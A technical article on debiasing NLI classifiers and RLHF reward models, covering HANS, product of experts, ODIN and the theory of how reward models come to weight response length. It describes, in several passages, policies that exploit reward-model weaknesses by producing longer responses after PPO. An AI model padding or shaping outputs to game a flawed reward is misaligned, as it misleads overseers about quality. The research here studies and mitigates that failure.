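# Debiasing classifiers and debiasing reward models: what changes when a policy optimizes against the model

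## What does it mean to debias a classifier, and what does it mean to debias a reward model?

Debiasing a machine learning model means changing its training data, loss function or scores so that the model relies less on some surface property of its input. This property usually predicts the right answer in the training data more strongly than it should, such as the word "not" in a sentence or the length of a reply. Such a property is called a biasing feature, and a model that relies on it in place of the intended judgement has learned a shortcut.

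Much of the work on debiasing text classifiers developed around natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers now apply the same ideas to reward models. A reward model gives a numerical score to a language model's response, and further training pushes the language model toward responses with higher scores. The two problems look similar because in both, a network trained on human labels learns to rely on a surface cue that happens to correlate with those labels, and debiasing aims to remove the cue's influence.

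### The classifier

An NLI item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, neutral if it might be true, and contradiction if it is definitely not true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, one of the large NLI datasets. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." This entails that there are at least three people on a loading dock, is neutral about whether she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

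Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and in its more varied successor, MultiNLI (often shortened to MNLI). Each worker saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind, and workers who want to get through the job fall back on habits. They drop a detail to write an entailment, add a purpose to write a neutral sentence, and put in a "not" to write a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues measured how much these habits reveal by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, where always guessing the most common label gets 34%, and about 53% of MultiNLI, where guessing gets 35%. Negation words such as "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. Length, which later became a concern in reward models, also predicted the label. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (roughly, words) were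 neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer were entailments.

Full NLI models, which did see the premise, relied on the same cues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues retested scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of that gap may exist because the other items are harder. The fault in the data is the mix of examples, in which "not" appears with one label far too often. The labels themselves could all be correct, as with the sentence about the bamboo sticks, which does contradict its premise.

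Word overlap is the other classic bias, and it favors entailment. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) illustrates it with the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge." The correct label is entailment. A classifier can reach it by working out who paid whom, or just by checking that the premise contains the words of the hypothesis. Training on MNLI does little to discourage the second method, because full overlap goes with entailment in 2,158 training examples and with a different label in only 261. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a classifier can handle them with a separate rule about negation and still rely on overlap elsewhere.

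To find out which method classifiers had learned, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a challenge set, which is a fixed test set on which a known shortcut gives wrong answers. HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In every pair the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise, but it follows from the premise in only half of them. For example, "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", though the words match. Either person could plausibly have paid the other, so a classifier cannot answer from plausibility alone. A classifier that treats word overlap as entailment will get half of HANS wrong.

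That is close to what happened with BERT-base, a pre-trained language model that was then a common starting point for such classifiers. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) reports that, after fine-tuning on MNLI, it was right on 99.2% of the entailment items in HANS and 12.9% of the non-entailment items. The average, 56%, could pass for weak guessing, but guessing would not explain so large a gap between the two scores. People find HANS hard as well, but the crowd workers whom McCoy and colleagues tested scored about the same on both kinds of item, with 75% on entailment and 77% on non-entailment. The size of BERT's failure depends on the test, and it was much smaller on another set of high-overlap pairs, but the direction of the error is hard to explain without the shortcut.

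These results are dated. BERT is from 2018, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model from 2019, already reached 56.2% on the same non-entailment items. But the method from that period is still in use. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) describes it as naming the bias, training the classifier with some correction for it, and then reporting accuracy both on a test set where the bias no longer helps and on ordinary test data. The correction can go into the data or the loss. McCoy and colleagues changed the data by adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its original size, and most of their classifiers then did very well on HANS. Product of experts changes the loss by training the classifier together with a weak model whose only input is the biasing feature.

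To debias a classifier, then, is to raise its score on the challenge set without lowering its score on ordinary items. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) pointed out that the leading methods of the time gained accuracy on the challenge sets but lost it on the original test data, and they asked whether the methods improved understanding or just biased the models in some other direction. For a classifier, accuracy on these two kinds of data is mostly enough to answer that question. The experiment doesn't use the classifier's predictions after scoring them, so they have no effect on which sentences come next.

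### The reward model

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model, now called the policy, by sampling its responses and scoring them with the reward model. Modern systems are also trained by fine-tuning on example answers and by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. RLHF is used mainly for qualities that can't be checked mechanically, such as style and tone, which are also the qualities that a surface cue can most easily stand in for.

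The training data are comparisons, each with a prompt x, a response y⁺ that a person preferred and a response y⁻ that the person rejected. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early and influential case from OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The labels are matters of judgement, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on a sample of these comparisons.

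A comparison says which response won and gives neither of them a grade. To get a score for a single response out of such data, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference between two scores:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

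Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training then picks the scores under which the recorded choices are most likely, which amounts to minimizing the average over the dataset of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes how developers often take a pre-trained language model and replace its final layer with a small component that outputs a single number, the score. If the preferred response in a comparison leads by 2 points, the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by 1 point, the loss is about 1.31, and training raises its score relative to the other response's. Only differences between scores enter the loss, so adding ten points to every response to a given prompt would not change the fit,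 and the zero point is a matter of convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

The last step uses the score as a target. Simply maximizing it goes badly, because the reward model is only an approximation and the policy can drift toward responses that exploit its weaknesses. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy π_ref, the language model as it stood before this training:

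maximize over π: average score of responses drawn from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge, and β sets how heavily it is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its responses from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on.

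This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state in the form that most later work uses:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. For a single prompt, substituting the definition of the KL divergence turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). Since β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy and a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when π equals π_opt. The best policy is therefore the old one with every response reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by β. If β is 0.5 and one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other goes up by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Actual training approximates this solution, typically with proximal policy optimization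 (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. It still pushes the policy toward a solution that depends on the whole score, including any part that comes from a surface feature.

### Length bias

Length is the surface feature researchers have studied most in reward models. Liu and colleagues reproduce a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A person asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another used thirty-three words to name Cyril Ramaphosa and add that political positions can change and that it is good to check recent sources. The person was right to prefer the long answer, since Zuma had left office. But that answer was both correct and much longer, so a reward model could fit this comparison equally well by rewarding correctness or length. If the short answer had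 been "Cyril Ramaphosa" and the reward model still scored the long answer far higher for its length alone, that would be length bias.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes length bias as reward models often giving high scores to long responses regardless of how helpful they are. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, define it more carefully. They require only that length make no difference to the score when correctness stays fixed, so that wordiness alone never puts a wrong answer ahead of a right one. Their test uses school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise right answer (171 words) and a padded right answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should pick the right answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the right one is padded.

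None of the five reward models tested passed. An older one, built on the DeBERTa language model, scored padded answers too high. Several newer ones, which their developers had trained on data curated to remove the bias towards long answers, scored padded answers so low that a concise wrong answer could beat a padded correct one. "Length bias" therefore has to cover errors in both directions, but the familiar one-line definition covers only the bias towards long answers.

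*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three comparison datasets and found that the longer response was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of pairs. This imbalance is mild, and some of it is surely deserved, since a longer answer can hold more information. But the reward models trained on these datasets scored longer responses much higher. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. The dataset with the weakest imbalance produced the strongest correlation, so the share of pairs won by the longer response is a poor guide to how strongly the reward model will favor length. After PPO, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on the first dataset, from 203 to 257 on the second and from 59 to 94 on the third.

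*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) uses a benchmark to define what counts as debiasing a reward model, much as the NLI researchers did for classifiers. The benchmark, RM-Bench, takes pairs of right and wrong responses and has a language model rewrite each response in a short version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed version with Markdown formatting. The right response is longer or more richly formatted on the Easy split, and the wrong response is on the Hard split. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way from Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, a less severe version of BERT's pattern on HANS. By this standard, debiasing the reward model means raising its Hard score while maintaining its overall accuracy.

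RM-Bench is a fixed list of prompts and responses, just as HANS is a fixed list of sentence pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls such a list the audit distribution and contrasts it with the policy-induced distribution, which is the set of responses a policy produces after it has been optimized against the reward model. NLI experiments have no counterpart to the policy-induced distribution. The table compares the two settings, which differ in the form of the label, the nature of the feature and the use of the output, which also changes what a test has to cover.

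| | NLI classifier | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Label | One of three classes for a premise and a hypothesis | A person's choice between two responses to a prompt |
| Biasing feature | Typically a cue word or full word overlap, present or absent | Typically length, which varies by degree and is partly deserved |
| Use of the output | A prediction, scored once | A score that a policy's training then raises |
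| Test | A fixed challenge set, such as HANS | A fixed audit distribution, such as RM-Bench, and also the policy-induced distribution |

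## Which classifier methods were carried over to reward models, and what was measured?

Product of experts, which uses a weak model of the bias during training and then discards it, is the method that moved most directly from NLI to reward models. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a reward model four years after the first NLI experiments, with length as the biasing feature.

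### Product of experts in NLI

The weak model is called the bias-only model. In their HANS experiments, Clark and colleagues used a small linear classifier that saw a few measures of word overlap, such as whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The main model, BERT, read both sentences in full. For each training example, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities for each class k, rescales the products so that they sum to one, and computes the loss on the result:

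p_combined(k) ∝ p_main(k) · p_bias(k).

Only the main model learns from this loss, and it makes the predictions alone at test time.

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, arrived at the same combination by adding the two models' scores before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. In this "residual fitting", the main model learns whatever the bias-only model leaves unexplained. Both groups trained the bias-only model first and then kept it fixed. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, trained the two models at the same time, with a separate loss for the bias-only one.

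This works because the gradient on the main model's score for the correct class y has size 1 − p_combined(y). Take an example with two classes, where the main model gives each a probability of 50%. If the main model were trained alone, the gradient would be 0.5. If the bias-only model gives the right answer 90%, the combined probability is also 90% and the gradient shrinks to 0.1. If the bias-only model gives the right answer only 10%, the gradient grows to 0.9. So the main model learns little from examples that word overlap already gets right, and a lot from those that it gets wrong. A bias-only model that is certain and correct reduces the gradient to zero, and one that gives every class the same probability leaves the gradient unchanged. As He and colleagues point out, if a cue revealed the answer to every training example, the main model would have nothing to learn from, and the researchers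 would need other data.

Clark and colleagues tested this and several alternatives with BERT. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training method | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.40 | 84.24 |
| Product of experts | 67.92 | 82.97 |
| Reweighting | 69.19 | 83.54 |
| Learned mixing | 64.00 | 84.29 |
| Learned mixing with an entropy penalty | 66.15 | 83.97 |

Product of experts raised accuracy by 5.5 points on HANS and lowered it by 1.3 on MNLI. Reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the right answer, did better on both. In learned mixing, the main model computes how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example. An entropy penalty keeps that weight from going to zero, but Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength on the test set. Their BERT results also varied widely between runs, so small gaps in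 the table mean little. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues averaged four runs and found a similar gain for product of experts, from 61.9% to 66.3% on HANS. A stronger form of reweighting reached 69.3%.

Reweighting helps less when the cue is weak, however, as length is in preference data. In one of Clark and colleagues' artificial datasets, the cue only ruled out one of the three classes. The bias-only model therefore assigned the correct class a probability of about 50% on almost every example, and the weights were nearly all equal. Reweighting raised accuracy on unbiased test data from 68.1% to 70.4%, while product of experts raised it to 77.3%. In Singhal and colleagues' preference datasets, the longer response was preferred in only a modest majority of pairs, so a model given only the lengths could rarely predict the preferred response with confidence.

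The gains also depend on a good choice of bias-only model. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues gave theirs only the hypothesis, accuracy on HANS fell from 61.9% to 60.4%. HANS tests whether a model relies on word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which a bias-only model can't measure without the premise. The main model also has to be strong enough to learn features other than the bias. When He and colleagues used a bias-only model based on word overlap, BERT's MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.7%, but that of an older model that ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 58.8%.

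A subtler problem is that the multiplication assumes the biasing feature and the rest of the input are independent given the label. Clark and colleagues deliberately violated this assumption. They started each hypothesis with a token that usually matched the label, and added a second token at the end to mark the examples where the first was random. The bias-only model saw only the first token. On the marked examples, the main model learned to cancel out the bias-only model's contribution, and it kept doing so after the bias-only model was removed. This biased it against the class that the first token indicated, which it gave an average probability of 22.5%, compared with 33% for an unbiased model.

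### The same loss for comparisons

To apply product of experts to a reward model, treat each comparison as a classification with two classes, "A is better" and "B is better". Let m be the main expert's score and b the bias expert's, and write Δm = m(x, A) − m(x, B) and Δb = b(x, A) − b(x, B). Under the Bradley-Terry model the main expert gives "A is better" a probability of σ(Δm) and "B is better" a probability of σ(−Δm), and likewise for the bias expert. Multiplying and rescaling gives

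σ(Δm)σ(Δb) / [ σ(Δm)σ(Δb) + σ(−Δm)σ(−Δb) ] = σ(Δm + Δb),

because σ(z)/σ(−z) = e^z. The experts' score differences add inside the logistic function, and the loss for a comparison that A won is −log σ(Δm + Δb). In other words, one fits an ordinary reward model whose score is m + b and then deletes b. The gradient behaves as it does in NLI. A bias expert that favors the winner by 2.2 points gives it 90%, and an undecided main expert gets a push of 0.1.

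The formula that Shen and colleagues print is different. They define a combined score for each response,

r̂(x, y) = softmax( log r_φ(x, y) + log r_ψ(x, y) ),

where r_φ is the main expert's score and r_ψ the bias expert's, and put the difference between the two responses' combined scores inside the logistic function. This looks like Clark and colleagues' formula with scores in place of probabilities, and it doesn't work as written. Scores can be negative, as some of the averages in the paper are, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Even with positive scores, if the softmax runs over the two responses, then r̂ lies between 0 and 1, the difference can't exceed 1, and the combined model could never be more than 73% confident in any comparison. Perhaps the experiments used the sum derived above, but the paper doesn't settle it.

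### Product of experts against length bias

Shen and colleagues use a language model with 7 billion parameters as the main expert and one with 560 million as the bias expert. They try to keep the bias expert from learning much besides response length, though they don't give it the length as an input. The bias expert is small and has a higher learning rate, on the theory that such models pick up simpler patterns, and they add random noise to its inputs to blur the meaning of the words. They train the two experts together, then use only the main expert's scores for PPO.

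The bias expert probably learned more than length. When Shen and colleagues varied model size, the bias expert's accuracy on human preferences rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion, always within a percentage point of the main expert's. A small model can detect length about as well as a large one, so the improvement must come from something else.

The experiments used two preference datasets, rm-static and Anthropic's HH, which contains comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. PPO used a KL penalty of β = 0.05 and capped each response at 512 tokens. The table gives average response lengths on the HH prompts for three starting models.

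| Starting model | Before PPO | PPO, ordinary reward model | PPO, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 |

Some of these averages exceed the cap, so either they aren't measured in tokens or the cap didn't apply during evaluation. Even so, responses still grew in all three cases, but by about half as much. For Alpaca, the growth fell from 176 to 73.

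The case for better quality depends on direct comparisons between Alpaca policies. Human judges gave the product-of-experts policy a win rate of 57.5% against the policy trained on the ordinary reward model, counting ties as half a win, and GPT-4 gave it 59.6%. Shen and colleagues say they used only a limited number of samples for the human evaluation. They claim that their policies get higher reward scores with shorter responses, but their figures on HH don't support this. They scored each policy with five reward models, and for the LLaMA and Alpaca policies, nine of the ten averages were lower with product of experts than with the ordinary reward model. The lower scores aren't necessarily bad, since a reward model with a length bias should score shorter responses lower.

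On the HH evaluation data, the correlation between length and reward model score fell only modestly, from 0.39 to 0.30 for BLOOMZ, from 0.28 to 0.22 for LLaMA and from 0.18 to 0.15 for Alpaca. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

### ODIN

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, dealt with length more explicitly. Their reward model is a single network with two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. The ranking loss uses the sum of the two:

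−log σ( Δr_quality + Δr_length ).

This is the pairwise product of experts, with the length head as the bias expert. ODIN adds two terms to separate what the heads learn. The first penalizes any correlation, positive or negative, between the quality score and the token count, and rewards a correlation between the length score and the token count. The second pushes the two heads to use different directions in the network's internal representation. After training, Chen and colleagues discard the length head and use the quality head as the reward.

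ODIN started from the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna and was trained on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written and human-ranked conversations. The rank correlation between length and score (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. This result is much clearer than that of Shen and colleagues, but ODIN used different data and a method that targets the correlation directly.

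With ODIN, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where people had preferred the longer response, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where they had preferred the shorter one. ODIN therefore still scored the longer response higher in more than half of the pairs where people had preferred the shorter one. This can happen even when the correlation between score and length is near zero, because the correlation can pool responses to different prompts, while accuracy depends on differences between responses to the same prompt. Some of the gap between the two accuracies may also be justified, if longer responses tend to win by a clearer margin than shorter ones do.

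To evaluate the policies, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their responses with those of the original Vicuna on 300 prompts. Because GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, they plotted each policy's result against its average response length and compared the methods at equal lengths. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN did best under both PPO and ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. Eight college students also compared ODIN policies with policies trained on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty, and preferred ODIN's responses at all three lengths tested.

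Lamparth and colleagues accept that ODIN's policies did better at equal length, but they note that the main results compare each policy with the starting model, not with competing policies. The only direct comparison is between ODIN and the length penalty, so ODIN is never compared directly with an unmodified reward model. However, the baseline results already include runs with a length penalty or clipped rewards, which makes them harder to beat.

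### Later tests

Later papers have mostly used these methods as baselines for their own. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran PPO with a product-of-experts reward model and averaged the policy's accuracy over nine benchmarks, including school mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. Compared with their baseline, the average rose by 0.3 points starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and by 2.2 points starting from a Llama 3 model that had not yet had preference training. Their own method raised it by 3.4 and 3.6 points, respectively. Some individual scores for Llama 3.1 changed much more than the average, with a trivia benchmark up by 16 points and a reading benchmark down by 6. The benchmarks test ability, so they are only indirect evidence about length bias.

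There is some doubt about what this baseline was, because Li and colleagues describe Shen and colleagues' method as a second head that predicts length, which sounds more like ODIN than like a separate small model with noisy inputs. Li and colleagues' figures on length bias are more informative. In their training data, the preferred responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones, but an ordinary reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with length on RM-Bench. Their own method had the lowest correlation of those they compared, at 0.47.

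*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the main criticism of ODIN, which is that it and the length penalty both assume a linear effect of length. Chen and colleagues had already partly answered this, since ODIN's rank correlations also vanished and those don't depend on linearity. But rank correlations can miss an effect that changes direction, such as a score that rises with length up to a point and then falls. Later methods fit the curve itself. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) object more generally that methods of this kind often work in practice but may offer no theoretical guarantee. They didn't test ODIN or the length penalty.

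### What dropping the bias expert leaves behind

The guarantee is missing because the ranking loss can't determine which expert should hold the effect of length, even though only one expert is kept after training. If the main expert's score gains a term c·L, where L is the length of the response, and the bias expert's score loses the same term, the sum of the scores, m + b, doesn't change, and neither does the loss. The two-stage NLI method avoids this form of the problem because it fixes the bias-only model before training the main model. Shen and colleagues train both experts on the joint loss alone, so the split depends on model size, learning rate and noise. ODIN's extra loss terms constrain the split more tightly, but only through correlations with length.

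For a classifier, an imperfect split often does no harm, because accuracy depends only on which class the main model ranks first. If a leftover preference for word overlap raises the probability of entailment from 70% to 80%, the prediction and the accuracy stay the same.

Policy training uses the value of each score, not only which response scores higher, so the scale of the main expert's scores matters. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. The main expert learned its scores as one part of a sum, and nothing ensures that they have the same spread as an ordinary reward model's. If their spread is smaller, a policy trained with the same β might stay closer to the reference policy, and its responses might stay shorter for that reason alone. Shen and colleagues limited this effect by normalizing and clipping the scores during PPO, and Chen and colleagues'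 comparison at equal lengths also guards against it. If the scores still rise with length, neither step removes that slope, and the policy can exploit it even where it is too small to change which of two responses wins.

One of Shen and colleagues' results suggests that the debiased reward models kept some of the bias. They trained an Alpaca policy with the bias expert as its only reward. On the rm-static prompts, this bias-only policy's responses averaged 713 in length, close to the 721 of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. A separate reward model, built on GPT-J, gave it the lowest average score of the four Alpaca policies, 0.152 against 0.289 for the product-of-experts policy. Both debiased reward models gave it the highest average score, with the LLaMA version averaging 3.845 for it and 3.428 for the product-of-experts policy. On HH, the LLaMA version again ranked the bias-only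 policy first, but the BLOOMZ version ranked it last.

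## What changes when the label is a comparison?

An NLI label describes a single item, but a preference label only compares two responses to the same prompt, so it gives a reward model less information about the score either response should get. An annotator who likes long answers may also choose one even when it is no better, a kind of error that is rare in NLI labels.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

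The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt to every response's score doesn't change the fit. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory, a chain of comparisons must link every pair of items for the comparisons to determine all the scores up to one shared constant. Preference data don't meet this condition, because people compare a response only with other responses to the same prompt. If every response had its own free score, the data would leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt.

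A reward model uses one network for all prompts, which restricts f but doesn't determine it. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), scores learned in RLHF can be meaningfully compared only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If annotators compared poems only with poems and programs only with programs, a score of 4 for a poem and 3 for a program wouldn't show that the poem was the better response.

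This freedom does little harm in policy training. In the formula for the optimal policy, f(x) multiplies every response to a prompt by the same factor, and the normalizing term Z(x) cancels it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, makes use of this. Solving the same formula for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

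The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. DPO puts the first term into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Much of the theory in this area is about DPO, but it also applies to reward models because the loss has the same form.

The scale of the scores matters more, because doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but affects the policy like halving β. The Bradley-Terry model ties the scale to the data, but the scale then depends partly on how consistently people choose. If 73% of annotators pick the better of two responses, the fitted gap between their scores is about 1 point. If a more careful group picks the same response 88% of the time, the gap is about 2 points. With β = 1, the first gap multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other by 2.7 and the second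 by 7.4, though the responses are the same. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) makes the point more generally for a score that is a weighted sum of several rewards. Multiplying the weights and the randomness of the choices by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the paper fixes the scale by requiring the weights to sum to one.

Changing the reward model's scale affects quality and length equally, so the trade-off between them stays the same. However, the policy moves a different distance, and a test that only counts correct rankings can't detect the change of scale.

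### When the label itself is biased

In NLI, a cue word such as "not" can predict the label even when every label is correct, so a more balanced mix of examples would solve the problem. But when an annotator compares two equally good answers and picks the longer one, the label records a difference in quality that doesn't exist.

A taste that annotators share causes systematic label errors, which don't average out with more labels the way careless mistakes do. Accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't expose these errors either, because the held-out labels contain them too, and a reward model that learns the annotators' taste will predict those labels better. NLI researchers could build HANS from templates because grammar determines whether one sentence follows from another. Most preference data has no such independent check.

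Researchers also can't easily tell from the comparisons alone whether annotators have this bias. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) studied 700,000 comparisons from a mixture of public datasets. The preferred response was the longer one about 60% of the time. Annotators may have liked length, or the better answers may just have been longer. Liu and colleagues prove that the data can't always separate these explanations, using the extreme case in which quality and length are perfectly correlated. If the two always have the same value, a score of 2 × quality gives the same predictions as quality + length. Real correlations are weaker, but nobody observes quality directly, so researchers can't simply hold it fixed and measure the effect of length. Some of that effect may also be deserved, as the next section discusses.

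### How a reward model acquires a weight on length

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that preference training generally produces a bias even if annotators care only about quality. They describe each response by a list of features φ, which includes "causal" features that determine its true quality and "spurious" ones such as length. The response's score is the sum of these features weighted by θ. Each comparison then depends only on Δφ = φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻), the winner's features minus the loser's.

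The result depends on two averages over the training distribution. The vector μ is the average of Δφ, and shows how far winners exceed losers on each feature. The matrix Σ is the average of ΔφΔφᵀ. Its diagonal contains the mean square of each feature's difference, and the other entries show how the differences go together. If the predicted score differences are small, σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4, with an error below 0.02 when z is between −1 and 1. The average gradient of the loss is then

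−(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σθ,

and setting it to zero gives the weights at which training settles:

θ = (2/β) Σ⁻¹μ.

In DPO, θ is the change from the reference policy's weights. For an ordinary reward model, β is 1 and the weights start from zero.

Take one quality feature and one length feature, with β = 1. Let the mean square of each difference be 1 and the mean product of the two be 0.5, so that better responses tend to be longer. Let winners exceed losers in quality by 0.2 on average. The formula for the length weight becomes

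θ_length = (8/3) × (mean length difference − 0.1).

| Mean length difference, winner minus loser | Quality weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | +0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |

Moya and colleagues identify two sources of the length weight. The first is mean bias, in which winners are longer than losers on average. It would be the only source if quality and length were uncorrelated. The second, which they call correlation leakage, comes from the correlation between length and quality, and it can produce a length weight even when winners and losers are equally long on average. The length weight can be negative, as in the bottom row of the table, although the word "leakage" suggests that length takes over some of quality's positive weight.

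Quality alone should make winners longer than losers by 0.1 on average. If winners aren't longer, long responses have won less often than their quality would predict, and the reward model learns to penalize length. A developer who saw a mean difference of 0.2 and balanced the data until it was 0, leaving the other averages alone, would change the weight on length from +0.27 to −0.27. Fein and colleagues found that several of the newer reward models they tested scored padded answers too low after their developers had curated the data against length bias. This kind of overcorrection may help explain that result, though the study didn't test it.

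More data of the same kind doesn't change the result, because μ and Σ describe the distribution that the comparisons come from. A larger sample only makes the estimates of them more precise. Moya and colleagues split the loss in performance on new data into an estimation error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and an error due to the change in distribution, which doesn't. The second error arises only if the model gives weight to length and the relation between length and quality changes. If that relation stays the same, the weight does no harm and may help predict labels.

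They also trained a small neural network on 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons and tested it with the spurious correlation reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training data grew.

### When the bias should be zero

The theorem of Moya and colleagues states that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if mean bias or a correlation is present. In a footnote, they define "generically" as outside a set of cases of measure zero. In the example, the exceptions are the cases where the mean length difference is exactly half the mean quality difference. If μ and Σ were arbitrary numbers, an exact match would be a remarkable coincidence.

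But an unbiased annotator produces this match too. Suppose annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with scores that depend only on quality, and the reward model observes quality accurately. For small score differences, the mean length difference is then 0.5 times the mean quality difference, or 0.1, and the length weight is zero. The length weight is also zero without the small-difference approximation, because a reward model with the annotators' quality weight and no length weight gives the true probability of every choice, and no other weights achieve as low an expected loss if Σ is invertible. More data would then help by bringing the fitted length weight closer to zero.

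The theorem's assumptions nearly describe this case. Moya and colleagues assume that changing the spurious features without changing the causal ones never changes people's preferences, so the true spurious weights are zero. They correctly say that the theory depends only on the averages and doesn't need Bradley-Terry annotators, but this means the theorem also covers averages that no unbiased Bradley-Terry annotator could produce. A length bias must have some other cause.

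In the table's first row, the reward model has learned the preferences of biased annotators, who value a unit of length as much as a unit of quality. In the last row, the annotators have the opposite bias and penalize length half as much as they reward quality. Selectively balancing the data can also make a reward model penalize length.

Missing or noisy quality features can make a reward model put weight on length even when annotators are unbiased. For example, suppose the mean length difference is 0.1 and the reward model measures quality with an error as large as the true variation. The length weight rises from 0 to 0.11, and the quality weight falls from 0.40 to 0.17. If the reward model can't measure quality at all, the length weight is 0.20. Length is useful here because it provides information about quality that the reward model lacks. This is probably the most realistic of the failures,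 since a language model can detect length easily but often can't tell whether an answer is correct.

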